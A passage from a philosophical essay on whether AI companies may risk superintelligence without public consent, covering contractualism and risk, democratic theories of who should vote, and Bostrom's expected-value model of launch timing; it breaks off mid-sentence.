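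Scanlon compares objections one person at a time and doesn't allow them to be added up. Steuwer (2021) retells Scanlon's best-known example in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. Jones is suffering painful electric shocks after an accident in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes for millions of viewers. If the viewers' annoyance were added together, it might outweigh Jones's pain. Scanlon compares Jones's pain with each viewer's annoyance separately, so he concludes that Jones should be rescued however many people are watching.

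Applied to AI, this forbids endangering anyone's life to give billions of people a slightly better search engine. It less clearly forbids endangering lives to cure the dying, because a dying person's objection to delay is also a matter of life and death.

The theory gets harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. Ex ante contractualists judge a principle by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a person at risk can object only to her small chance of dying. Ex post contractualists judge it by what they expect will actually happen to people, even if they can't yet say to whom, which allows a stronger objection on behalf of whoever dies. The most influential defence of the ex ante view is Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Scanlon had favoured the ex post view but has since changed his position, and he credits Frick.

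In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) describes Frick's main example before attacking his conclusion. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine will certainly save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die. An ex post contractualist chooses the first vaccine, because some child will almost certainly die from the second, and death is worse than a paralysed leg.

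Frick would choose the second. Consider a single child, Ann, and score a life in full health at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The first vaccine gives Ann 8. The second gives her an expected 9.99:

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Anyone who cared only about Ann would give her the second vaccine, and the same is true of each of the other 999,999 children. Frick concludes that if one option gives everyone better prospects than any alternative, people should choose it, which is known as the ex ante Pareto principle. A company could use this principle without the public's agreement by arguing that superintelligence improves every person's prospects.

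The ex ante view also avoids the awkward conclusion that air travel should be banned. A simple ex post view implies this because debris will eventually hit someone under a flight path, and losing an arm is worse than missing a holiday. Endörfer thinks ex post contractualists can avoid the conclusion if airlines properly compensate the people who are hit, but compensation is impossible when the harm is extinction.

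Rüger finds Frick's argument "very seductive" but rejects it because of cases like this one. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which will kill the hostage inside, or at the other 25, which will crack and permanently disfigure the hostages inside. If you refuse to choose, he kills everyone. Disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, under contractualism you should save her, since no single disfigurement is nearly as bad as her death.

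Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. On Rüger's scale, shooting at that box gives every hostage an expected score of about 9.62, while shooting at the other boxes gives about 9.52. The ex ante view now favours killing whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see how making the boxes opaque could turn the wrong choice into the right one.

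Steuwer tries to rescue the ex ante view by asking whether the victim's fate is already settled. In one case, a cloud of dust over California will kill exactly one of 40 million people, someone with a rare genetic trait. Although nobody knows who that person is, they are certain to die, so they can object at full strength. In another case, a giant roulette wheel picks the victim at random, and before it spins nobody faces more than a one-in-40-million chance of dying. If the alternative were one man losing a leg, Steuwer would allow the wheel but not the dust. By the same reasoning, the hostage in the ordinary box can object at full strength whether or not anyone can see inside.

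Some critics think contractualism cannot handle risk. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma in which ex post contractualists struggle to justify the risks that most public policies create, while ex ante contractualists may end up doing ordinary cost–benefit analysis. Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011), goes further and argues that nobody can regulate everyday risks without letting small benefits to many people outweigh a risk of serious harm to one. An ex ante contractualist can reply that they still consider each person's prospects separately, so a project with large total benefits may be rejected because of what it does to a few people.

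Wong's objection to hypothetical consent, that people have not actually agreed, also applies to Scanlon's test. A car dealer may not take $20,000 from a customer's bank account just because the customer would have accepted the price if asked. Scanlon's defenders can accept this, since his theory is about which acts people can justify to one another, not what they have agreed to. In that case, passing his test gives a company a good argument to put to the public, but not permission to act without asking.

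### The game show

A thought experiment about a television game show illustrates what contractualism might imply about superintelligence. A contestant will open one of 100 identical briefcases on a stage. Sixty-five are empty, thirty contain a golden ticket that gives everyone in the audience $1 billion, and five contain poison gas that will kill everyone in the audience. Many of those present don't understand the rules, and a few people are racing to the stage to open a briefcase first. The numbers are illustrative.

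Consider first a version in which each of 200 audience members opens a briefcase of their own, and its contents affect nobody else. On average, 60 people become rich and ten die. In the original show, one briefcase decides for all 200. The average number of deaths is the same, but the possible outcomes are very different:

| | Separate briefcases | One shared briefcase |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of deaths | 10 | 10 |
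| Chance that at least one person dies | over 99.99% | 5% |
| Chance that everyone dies | practically zero | 5% |

If each player has a separate briefcase, contractualists would divide much as they do over the vaccines. Somebody will almost certainly die while others get rich, and an ex post contractualist gives that person's objection its full weight. If the players share one briefcase, they either all die or all get rich. Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should discount the worst-off person's objection, whoever that turns out to be, by that person's chance of escaping harm. In the shared game that chance is 95% for everyone, so the two kinds of contractualist have little to disagree about.

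This helps the AI company, because it removes the complaint that some people are being sacrificed for others. Yet most people would surely think it worse for a whole audience to die than for ten deaths to be scattered among 200 people, and far worse if the audience were all of humanity. That judgment is hard to explain under contractualism, which, as Rüger notes, allows only personal reasons and excludes reasons about the overall value of an outcome. The end of human history would matter only because of its effects on each individual.

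Although everyone in the audience faces the same odds, they don't have the same amount to gain or lose. A 30% chance of a fortune is worth a 5% chance of death only if the fortune is worth more than a sixth of the life one has left. A healthy six-year-old with 78 years ahead of her would have to value it at more than 13 of them. A man who will die in a year unless he can pay for treatment has much less to lose. Suppose the money is worth five years of life to the girl and 20 to the man:

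Girl: 0.30 × 5 − 0.05 × 78 = −2.4 years

Man: 0.30 × 20 − 0.05 × 1 ≈ +6 years

The game fails the ex ante Pareto test because it worsens the girl's prospects. But contractualists also have to compare the two objections. The man loses six expected years if the briefcase stays shut, and the girl loses 2.4 if it is opened, so his objection is stronger. It would still be stronger if he were the only sick person in a room with 199 healthy children, who together would lose 478 expected years, because contractualists compare objections one person at a time. The same rule that protected Jones from the football fans would therefore let one sick man gamble with everyone else's life.

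Contractualists might resist this result by arguing that dying at six is a greater burden than the number of years lost suggests. They can also draw on a distinction that Endörfer takes from the philosopher Rahul Kumar, that people may reject a principle either because of the burden it would place on them or because of what it means to allow that kind of conduct at all. Most people would have strong reason to reject a principle that let strangers risk their lives without asking them, even at favourable odds. This reply is sensible, but it makes the lack of consent an objection that a company has to answer, so hypothetical agreement can no longer simply replace consent.

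Attitudes to risk cause more trouble. Of two healthy women of the same age with identical prospects, one might take the gamble while the other would refuse a 5% chance of death however much money she was offered. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, argues that some people could reasonably reject the risk limits that contractualists have proposed, and that the theory should adjust for individual preferences. With vaccines, a doctor could offer each adult a choice, but the game show has only one briefcase, so it can't suit both women.

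The odds also matter. Daily Maverick quotes the campaigner Tristan Harris as saying that the heads of the leading AI companies believe there is an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies. He names no one, so the figures are hearsay. At those odds, the prize would have to be worth more than a quarter of the life one has left. That is a higher threshold than in the game show, but a cure for ageing might well meet it for some people.

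Contractualism is clearer about the race to the stage. Suppose a technician could X-ray the briefcases and remove most of the gas, but needed a week to do it. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's argument that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would bring similar benefits. Almost everyone in the audience could then object to opening a briefcase today, except anyone who would die within the week. More people would die during a longer delay, and an AI company would have to show that their objections to waiting outweighed the objections of everyone whom the delay would make safer.

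Hypothetical agreement may work better for less divisive questions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection. He asks which values to give an AI system but leaves aside whether anyone should build superintelligence. People who agreed that AI should respect human rights could still disagree about that.

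### The unconscious patient

A woman arrives at a hospital unconscious and bleeding after a car crash. The surgeon operates without her consent, and hardly anyone would say he wrongs her. She can't answer, she will die if he waits, and the operation is plainly for her benefit. She would almost certainly agree if she could.

A company might make a similar argument about humanity, saying that people are dying of diseases superintelligence could cure, that nobody can ask all eight billion people, and that most would presumably be grateful afterwards. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery may seem to support this argument, but the patient in his example is awake and makes the decision himself.

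The people at risk in Frick's vaccine example are children, so, as in the hospital case, they cannot speak for themselves. Somebody has to choose for Ann, and if things go badly, that person can at least tell her parents that the choice was the best one for her. Suppose instead that the virus threatens a million adults, and some of them say they would rather lose the use of a leg than take a one-in-1,000 chance of death. These adults have the same prospects as the children, but they can speak for themselves, so a doctor who secretly gave them the riskier vaccine because its expected value is higher (9.99 rather than 8) would be committing an assault.

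The surgeon's freedom to act on a guess also ends once he has better evidence of what the patient wants. If she wakes up and refuses further treatment, he has to stop. If he finds a signed card in her bag refusing blood transfusions, he can no longer assume she would agree to one. He also knows a good deal about the operation, which surgeons have performed many times, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence.

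The company's best answer is that humanity as a whole cannot reply. No one can speak for all of it, many people have never heard of the issue, and millions would die while the rest debated it. This is partly right, but the company could still ask some people, just as doctors who can't ask a patient look for relatives who know her. It could put its plans to elected governments or to a random sample of the public. It would learn that people disagree, and could then no longer presume that everyone would say yes.

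The analogy works better for infants, people with advanced dementia and those not yet born, who cannot answer. Somebody has to judge what is good for them. A surgeon is usually a reasonable choice because he has little to gain from operating on one stranger, but a company that expects to earn a fortune from superintelligence is a much worse one.

Suppose a town council could put an untested medicine in the water supply. If all 10,000 residents were unconscious, a disinterested doctor might fairly decide for them by weighing their interests. But if they were awake, and 6,000 wanted the medicine while 4,000 didn't, she couldn't treat the first group without exposing the second. The residents would need some way of deciding together, and knowing more about medicine than they do wouldn't entitle her to decide for them.

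## Democratic theory: who is owed a vote

If a town votes by 6,000 to 4,000 to put a medicine in its water supply, the 4,000 will have to drink it too, although they haven't consented. A vote lets a group act even though some of its members refuse, so it needs a justification other than consent.

In *Power Inversion Democracy*, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero explains why people who disagree might accept deciding by vote. They often need one another's help against a common threat, so going their separate ways may not work. If they waited until everyone agreed, they might never act. Voting lets them act while giving each person's view the same weight.

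The losers usually have several reasons to accept the result. They had as much influence as anyone else, they had a chance to persuade the others, and they may win next time. A town that regrets building a car park can vote to dig it up. But if the medicine kills everyone, the 4,000 will never get another vote. The other reasons then matter more, and it becomes especially important that the right people took part.

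Political theorists call the question of who should get a vote the boundary problem. A vote can't settle it, because someone would first have to decide who could take part. Suppose an American company wants to train a superintelligence at a data centre in Texas, and Congress must decide whether to allow it. Who should have a say?

### Everyone the decision affects

One natural answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace it to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". They illustrate it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from an enormous gun. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. People abroad have no democratic way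 to influence him, so their governments send spies, and one sends soldiers. Under the principle, everyone in the world should have had a say. A company building transformative AI would be in much the same position as the billionaire, because its decision would affect people abroad who have no democratic way to influence it.

The American political theorist Robert Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but its implications bothered him. A friend from Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in US elections, because the results mattered so much to them.

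Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, accepts implications of this kind. He starts from the fact that whom a decision affects depends on what is decided. Suppose Congress is considering sending $100 billion to Kenya, which would make Kenyans richer, while a refusal would leave their lives as they were. If only people affected by the actual outcome were entitled to vote, nobody could tell whether Kenyans qualified until the vote was over, and Congress could remove their claim by deciding against them. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any option might affect. Since somebody also has to choose the options, he includes people whom other possible options would have affected. On his view, practically everyone in the world should have a vote, at least through representatives, on practically everything.

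*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* defends Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but treats this as a reason to doubt the principle. The principle was meant to determine who gets a vote and who doesn't, and it can't do that if it includes everybody.

Goodin's conclusion is much less absurd for superintelligence than for a car park in Ohio. The car park could affect a Kenyan farmer only through some freakish chain of events, but superintelligence could kill him or cure his diseases. Even a refusal by Congress to allow it would affect him if it deprived him of a cure. The case for including him, and almost everyone else, therefore doesn't depend on remote possibilities.

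The principle still includes some people whose claim to a vote seems doubtful. In *The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, which asks who should share in governing a company, González-Ricoy and Magaña (2024) point out that the all-affected principle would include the company's competitors. Applied to AI, it would give a rival company's shareholders a vote on whether a developer could train its model, though they might care more about their share price than about safety. Defenders of the principle can reply that only people's most important interests should count. The shareholders would then have the same claim as everyone else, based on their interest in survival.

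The principle also leaves open what kind of say people should have. Fung and Gray observe that influence can mean a vote, a right to speak, or a rule that officials must review how their plans affect outsiders. The philosopher Laura Valentini, whose work they describe, lived in Britain as a foreigner during the Brexit referendum and couldn't vote. She thinks she was entitled to some influence because she helped sustain the country's shared institutions, not merely because the result affected her.

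The Kenyan farmer has not contributed to American institutions in this way, but he may have contributed to the model. In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies depend on data produced by society as a whole, so communities should own and manage that data together. Anyone who has posted a recipe or an opinion online could claim a small part in the result. That seems a good reason for a share of the profits, but it is a weaker reason for a vote on whether to risk extinction, since a farmer who has never been online has just as much to lose.

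### Everyone the decision binds

Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, examine the main alternative, the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone bound by a rule or an authority. Its rationale is that governments force people to obey rules, so those people should help make them. The principle fits existing borders fairly well. Texans must obey American law and can vote for Congress, while neither is true of most Kenyans.

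A company's decision to train a model probably doesn't subject anyone outside the company to its authority. The company can give its engineers orders and dismiss them if they disobey, but it can't give orders to the public. González-Ricoy and Magaña think this difference matters a great deal, and it is one reason they find the all-subjected principle more promising for companies, provided that other considerations of justice protect outsiders. On this view, the engineers might deserve a vote on whether to train the model, but people living next to the data centre would not.

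Congress's decision is different, because a law on AI training binds everyone in the United States and may also bind some foreigners. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin notes that states have long claimed the right to prosecute people who counterfeit their currency abroad, and that many now claim the right to prosecute terrorism anywhere in the world. If being bound by a law entitles people to vote on it, a great many foreigners should have a vote on these laws. Congress might similarly make it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to steal the company's model. Under this principle, a Kenyan would have a claim to vote on that law but not on whether the company could build the model, even though the model might kill him.

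A defender of the principle can answer that killing people is not the same as governing them. A driver who runs over a pedestrian has wronged her without governing her, and she needed a speed limit rather than a vote on his journey. Joseph Carens, another contributor to Fung and Gray's book, similarly thinks the most important question about immigration is what governments may justly do to migrants, not who takes part in the decision. This reply is sensible where good laws already protect outsiders. But the Kenyan has no obvious court that could stop an American company from endangering him, and until he has one, a say in the decision may be his only available protection.

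Superintelligence might also end up ruling people. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, expect that clubs, schools and government agencies would be tempted to let a machine design and enforce their rules if it were better at governing than most humans, and might later let it choose their priorities too. They imagine institutions doing this for convenience, without any rebellion by the machine. If they are right, the decision in Texas is partly about who will govern, and the all-subjected principle gives a vote to everyone who might have to obey.

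But this stretches the all-subjected principle, because nobody has to obey the machine yet. Once possible future rulers count, the principle expands much as Goodin's version of the all-affected principle did. Whether to stretch it depends on how likely people are to hand over control.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

The usual version of either principle would give equal votes to people with very different amounts to lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose instead that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". They use "stake" to mean how much difference the options make to a person's interests, so feeling strongly about an issue doesn't entitle anyone to extra votes. They accept equal votes in general elections, where citizens' stakes are roughly equal.

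In the first section's example of an early release, 60 customers who would each gain a net $50 outvoted 40 people who would each lose $100. If each person instead had one vote per dollar at stake, the 40 would win by 4,000 to 3,000.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general result. When a group chooses between options x and y, they give each person this many votes:

votes = | f(I(x)) − f(I(y)) |

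Here I(x) measures how well the person's interests fare under option x, and the vertical bars mean that a loss counts as much as a gain of the same size. The function f can give extra weight to people who are badly off. If f is the square root, for example, someone whose score would rise from 4 to 9 gets one vote, and so does someone whose score would rise from 100 to 121. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the higher total of f(I) wins, because the votes for it equal the total gain in f(I) among people who do better under it, and the votes against it equal the total loss among people who do worse.

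Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that voting is useful even when officials know how much a decision matters to people, because officials may still not know which outcome those people want. A new railway matters most to people along the line, but some will want a station and others will want quiet.

This answer doesn't fit superintelligence well. In the game show, the healthy girl stood to lose 2.4 expected years and the dying man to gain about six, so he would have two and a half votes for each of hers. Now add a woman with 30 years left to live who values the prize at five years of life. A 30% chance of the prize is worth 1.5 years to her, but a 5% chance of death takes away 1.5 expected years. Her expected gain is zero, so she gets no vote, and she would have good reason to object because the briefcase might kill her.

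Her stake could be measured by what she might win or lose, without multiplying by the odds. Almost everyone would then have a whole life at stake, and votes would have nearly equal weight. This seems to treat her more fairly, but it gives up the mathematical guarantee that the option with the greatest expected benefit wins.

The calculation also depends on the chance of disaster, which is the number people disagree about most. If the chance of poison gas were 0.1% instead of 5%, the girl would gain about 1.4 expected years rather than lose 2.4. Officials can tell who lives near a railway line, but they would have to decide how dangerous superintelligence is before they could tell who has most at stake in it. Whoever supplied that estimate would strongly influence the result.

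Theorists also dispute whether people with more at stake should have more voting power. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, observes that giving people influence in proportion to their stakes makes most sense if democracy is a method of adding up interests. Someone who values democracy because it treats people as equals may prefer one vote each. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that equal votes can be disrespectful too, when people who hardly care about a decision outvote those whose lives depend on it.

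Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, add that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how the decision affects her, not on what votes she has on other matters. A Kenyan would therefore have the same weight in a vote on superintelligence as an American with as much to lose, and would get no extra votes to make up for having no influence over the rest of American policy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey conclude that so many decisions now have worldwide consequences that their principle calls for some kind of world government.

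### Children and people not yet born

The three approaches would give people the following claims in the Texas case:

| | All-affected principle | All-subjected principle | Votes by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | A vote | A vote, because the law binds them | A vote |
| Adults elsewhere | A vote | A vote only on laws that bind them too | The same weight as Americans with equal stakes |
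| Children | A claim that others must exercise | A claim that others must exercise | Votes held by trustees |
| People not yet born | A claim, if possible effects count | A claim, if rules they may later live under count | Votes held by trustees |

A six-year-old may have more years to lose than anyone else in the country, but she can't yet judge how to protect them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have trustees use her share of power. On major political questions, they would make the whole electorate her trustee instead of giving her parents extra votes, because knowing what she needs this week gives parents no special insight into her long-term political interests. That way, her share of power doesn't depend on a single sick parent who would benefit from an early launch of transformative AI, though the electorate also includes many adults in that position.

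If each of the 10<sup>16</sup> future people in Bostrom's older estimate had one vote, their trustees would decide every vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey avoid this by letting the present electorate represent future generations. But if every voter receives an equal share of the future people's votes, each voter's influence grows by the same factor and the result doesn't change. The arrangement helps future people only if voters consider them when they vote. Many of those people will never exist if things go badly, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can have an interest in coming into existence.

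### Whether companies can act for the public

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the political scientists Erman and Furendal criticise the habit of judging AI policy only by its results, because this treats the goals as settled and ignores who chose them. They argue that AI governance is democratic only if the people affected by AI decide on its goals together.

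Erman and Furendal distinguish "democratic agents", who have authority to make decisions for others, from "agents of democracy", who strengthen values such as openness and accountability. An AI company could become an agent of democracy by publishing its safety tests and listening to critics. That would not entitle it to decide for the public, because nobody authorised it to. Such authority comes from an election or is delegated by an elected body, as states did when they gave the Red Cross a role in monitoring the laws of war under the Geneva Conventions. They think companies are unlikely to acquire it, since their influence comes from the market. So even if the Texas company consulted everyone and then made an excellent decision, the decision would not be democratic.

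Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide whether to build transformative AI at all. They call it self-evidently undemocratic for a few companies to make that choice alone, and they doubt that any board of directors can represent everyone whose life would change. A public vote in favour wouldn't fully satisfy them, because investors who have put tens of billions of dollars into a company will still shape its agenda, for example when it decides which data to use. They therefore want a large publicly funded AI programme to work alongside the private companies.

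Mushkani and colleagues propose a right to help shape the AI systems that affect one's life. This means having power over AI, including over how much risk is acceptable, rather than only being able to use it or complain. They compare AI to public utilities because it affects nearly everyone, people increasingly depend on it, and it needs collective management. The comparison fits AI that already helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place better than it fits a superintelligence that hasn't been trained, since nobody depends on one yet. The local AI councils they recommend could reasonably supervise software in a school, but a council in Nairobi could do little about a data centre in Texas.

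Others treat a good procedure as one aim among several. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) group their aims for policy into efficiency, allocation, population and process. A strong proposal would do well on all four, but the aims can conflict. They note, for instance, that people who care about their own long-term survival may want superintelligence soon enough to save them. They also say it might help to give one actor enough power to stabilise the world in an emergency, which would be hard to reconcile with giving everyone a vote. So someone could think a decision is more legitimate if the public makes it, and still accept a less democratic one to avoid a disaster.

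### Nobody voted on the printing press

Liberals can object that free societies have never decided on inventions by voting. No country held a referendum on the printing press, electricity or the internet. Voters would have been judging something they had never used, and those who expected to lose their jobs would have campaigned hardest against it. Instead, inventors tried things out and the public decided what to buy. Goodin himself says that the rival principles determine only who should vote on matters that people ought to settle by voting. Liberals can accept any of those principles and still deny that people ought to settle new technology that way.

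They can also deny that a company needs a mandate. Governments need one because they make people obey. A baker who opens a shop opposite another bakery may put its owner out of business, but she doesn't need his permission or the town's. On this view, OpenAI didn't need anyone's authorisation either. The philosopher Anna Stilz, also writing in Fung and Gray's book, points out that churches, universities and companies can legitimately run their own affairs without giving even their members equal votes.

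The public has some power over AI even without a special vote on it. Congress can license, tax or ban AI training, and voters can replace members of Congress who handle it badly. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) argues that calls for broad and direct participation rest on weak grounds, and that such participation would duplicate existing institutions. He adds that participation uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, and that it can also create moral problems. For example, retired people and professional campaigners can attend an evening public meeting about AI more easily than a nurse on a night shift. He would rather make existing government more democratic.

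A vote could also impose one group's values on everyone. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns about a kind of democracy that assumes the majority knows how people should live and pressures minorities to conform. In a market, a religious family can avoid chatbots while their neighbours use one to plan dinner. A majority vote to ban chatbots, or to put one in every classroom, would take that choice away from some people.

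These arguments are convincing about most AI. A town should not vote on whether a dentist may use a chatbot to book appointments. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, defend democratisation against eight common sceptical arguments but acknowledge that people still disagree about what the term means. This matters here because Himmelreich opposes involving more people in more decisions, and somebody could agree with him about every small decision and still want public approval for superintelligence.

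The liberal case is weaker for superintelligence because most of the safeguards it relies on work after something has gone wrong. Customers stop buying a bad product, courts make the company pay, and legislatures ban what has turned out to be dangerous, but none of this can happen after human extinction. The comparison with the baker also fails, because she threatens her rival's income and not his life. Liberals have long accepted that one person's freedom may be limited to protect others from harm. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reach the same limit from their own principle that people should decide alone when only they have a stake. That principle covers a person's beliefs but not what a person releases into the air.

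Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change each person's existing political views, so people don't have to agree on one theory first. A libertarian may think that a new phone needs nobody's approval, while a socialist may want a public board to review it. Both have reason to demand more approval than usual for a product that could kill people who never bought it and that nobody could recall.

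This is an argument for requiring permission before training, but Congress could grant it without a referendum. Nuclear power stations need a licence, and countries don't hold a national vote on each reactor. The liberal is therefore partly right that elected legislatures are enough. But a legislature may never make the decision. Lazar and Pascal complain that societies are choosing AGI by default. A liberal could answer that leaving something legal is a choice too, and that is fair if Congress has examined the question and decided to do nothing. If Congress hasn't examined it, though, its inaction shouldn't count as permission, just as it wouldn't for a company that wanted to start up a reactor.

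Congress also answers only to Americans. Stilz would be wary of giving everyone else a vote, because outsiders who don't share a people's political aims could then outvote that people. Her worry is serious for taxes or schools, where Americans would be right to resent being overruled by a worldwide majority. It has less force for a project that could kill the outsiders, since a people's right to govern itself doesn't include deciding whether other people live. A treaty between governments might be a better answer than a worldwide vote, but it would do little for people who can't vote in their own countries.

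### What voters know

Most voters know little about AI and have little reason to learn. One person's vote is very unlikely to change the result of a national election, let alone a worldwide one, so spending a month studying machine learning to prepare would be a poor use of her time. Stilz adds that voters across a continent or the world may lack the information and news media they need to defend their interests.

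In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how much depends on whether voters are slightly better or slightly worse than a coin toss. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each voter independently has the same chance of choosing it. The majority is then right with these probabilities:

| Each voter's chance of being right | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 84% | about 99.9% |
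| 45% | about 16% | about 0.1% |

A large electorate can therefore be much wiser or much more foolish than its members. Voters are also not independent. If most of them have seen the same misleading film about robots, a million votes may contain little more information than one.

Condorcet's result applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether the company's safety methods will work, and voters may do badly on that. But whether a cure for cancer is worth a 2% chance of extinction also depends on what people value, and engineers have no special authority on values. The philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes because he thought they understood the issues better and could judge them more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this because technical knowledge doesn't make someone understand other people's interests or want to serve them.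 Experts should have more influence only by giving reasons that persuade voters. Another reason for caution with AI is that many of the leading experts work for the companies that want permission to build it.

Donahue argues in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* that epistocracy, or rule by the most knowledgeable, would deprive a people of the chance to achieve something morally good together, even if the rulers were AI systems that avoided the usual faults of human experts. That loss is real but fairly small compared with a risk of extinction. If experts could reliably prevent a catastrophe that voters would cause, most people would probably want the experts to decide.

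Voters don't have to master the subject themselves, however, because they can elect representatives who have the time and staff to study it, or leave the details to a panel of citizens chosen at random. Few people could read a clinical trial, but voters already decide through their representatives how safe a drug must be before anyone may sell it, and leave regulators to check. The public could likewise set the highest risk it would accept from a superintelligence. That would work only if somebody could estimate the risk well enough to tell whether the company had met the limit.

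### Majorities that accept a risk for everyone

Suppose voters are well informed and 60% of them choose to let a company build transformative AI. The other 40% are in as much danger as if the company had built it without a vote.

The right to vote doesn't help people much if they are always going to lose. In ordinary politics, a group that loses one vote may win the next, but a persistent minority keeps losing. Abizadeh's *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* is concerned with such minorities and argues that majority rule is at odds with political equality. Stilz gives the example of the Navajo, who could lack the votes to protect their interests in a country as large as the United States.

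Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, make a similar point about companies that poll their users. Everyone has an interest in avoiding harassment, but most people may not recognise a threat that mainly affects one small group. They want people to be able to vote and also to challenge decisions through institutions such as courts. For superintelligence, a court could check whether the company had hidden its test results, or whether the project broke a promise to share the benefits. It would have to hear the case before training began.

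Weighting votes by stakes protects a minority that has more to lose than the majority, but it doesn't protect people who have the same amount to lose and are less willing to gamble.

A supermajority rule would offer more protection to a minority that opposes building transformative AI. If going ahead required two-thirds of the vote, 60% would not be enough. But the minority might be the people who want to go ahead. Healthy people might vote to wait while the seriously ill urged them to go ahead, and a higher threshold would make it even harder for the ill to win. Raising the threshold to 100% would give everyone a veto.

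The strongest reason to require a supermajority to approve the project, but not to reject it, is that voters can reconsider a rejection. Supporters can return the next year with better evidence of safety, whereas an approval that leads to extinction is final. But people who die during the delay don't get another vote either. A supermajority requirement is therefore easier to defend if a short delay would greatly improve safety than if the delay might last for decades and achieve little.

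## Expected-value models: would existing people gain from superintelligence?

About 62 million people die every year, and superintelligence might save many of those who would die during a delay. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is the fullest attempt to weigh these deaths against the risk of extinction. He makes the calculation on behalf of everyone alive without asking them, so non-participants have only the lowest grade of standing, which is to have their interests counted.

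### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, while people who refuse superintelligence will still die of something else. He compares it instead to a bypass operation for a heart patient who can expect to live only a few more months without one. The patient might still wait for a more skilful surgeon if he is likely to live that long.

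When a patient dies in surgery, his children survive, but a failed launch of superintelligence could kill them too. Bostrom sets aside part of this difference by taking a person-affecting view, which here means judging choices only by how they affect people who already exist. He therefore counts the children's deaths but not the loss of all later generations, even if people alive today care about that loss.

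### Launch now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the world either launches superintelligence today or never does. Without it, the average person lives another 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would still die in accidents, but they would live about 1,400 years on average.

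If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

1 − x > 40 / 1,400 ≈ 2.9%

x < 97.1%

So someone who cared only about her expected length of life would accept a 97% chance of immediate death. Hardly anyone would do this. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said it would be misleading to call such a risk "acceptable" based on this model, which shows only the point at which life expectancy starts to fall.

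The limit depends on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, perhaps because it failed to stop ageing, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. That is still far above the 2% that Aaronson was willing to accept.

### How long to wait

The world could also wait until superintelligence is safer. To find the best delay, Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction g each year. If the risk starts at p₀, then after t years it is:

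P(t) = p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>, where r = −ln(1 − g)

A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time t, are:

E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m₀t</sup>) / m₀ + e<sup>−m₀t</sup> × (1 − P(t)) / m₁

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years she would gain. At the best launch date, waiting a moment longer neither raises nor lowers E. Setting the derivative of E to zero gives the risk at which to launch:

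P(t*) = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Solving for the date gives:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk is already below that level, the best delay is zero.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, so that r is about 0.105. The formula says to launch when the risk reaches 18.6%, which takes about eight months. Bostrom's results for other cases vary widely:

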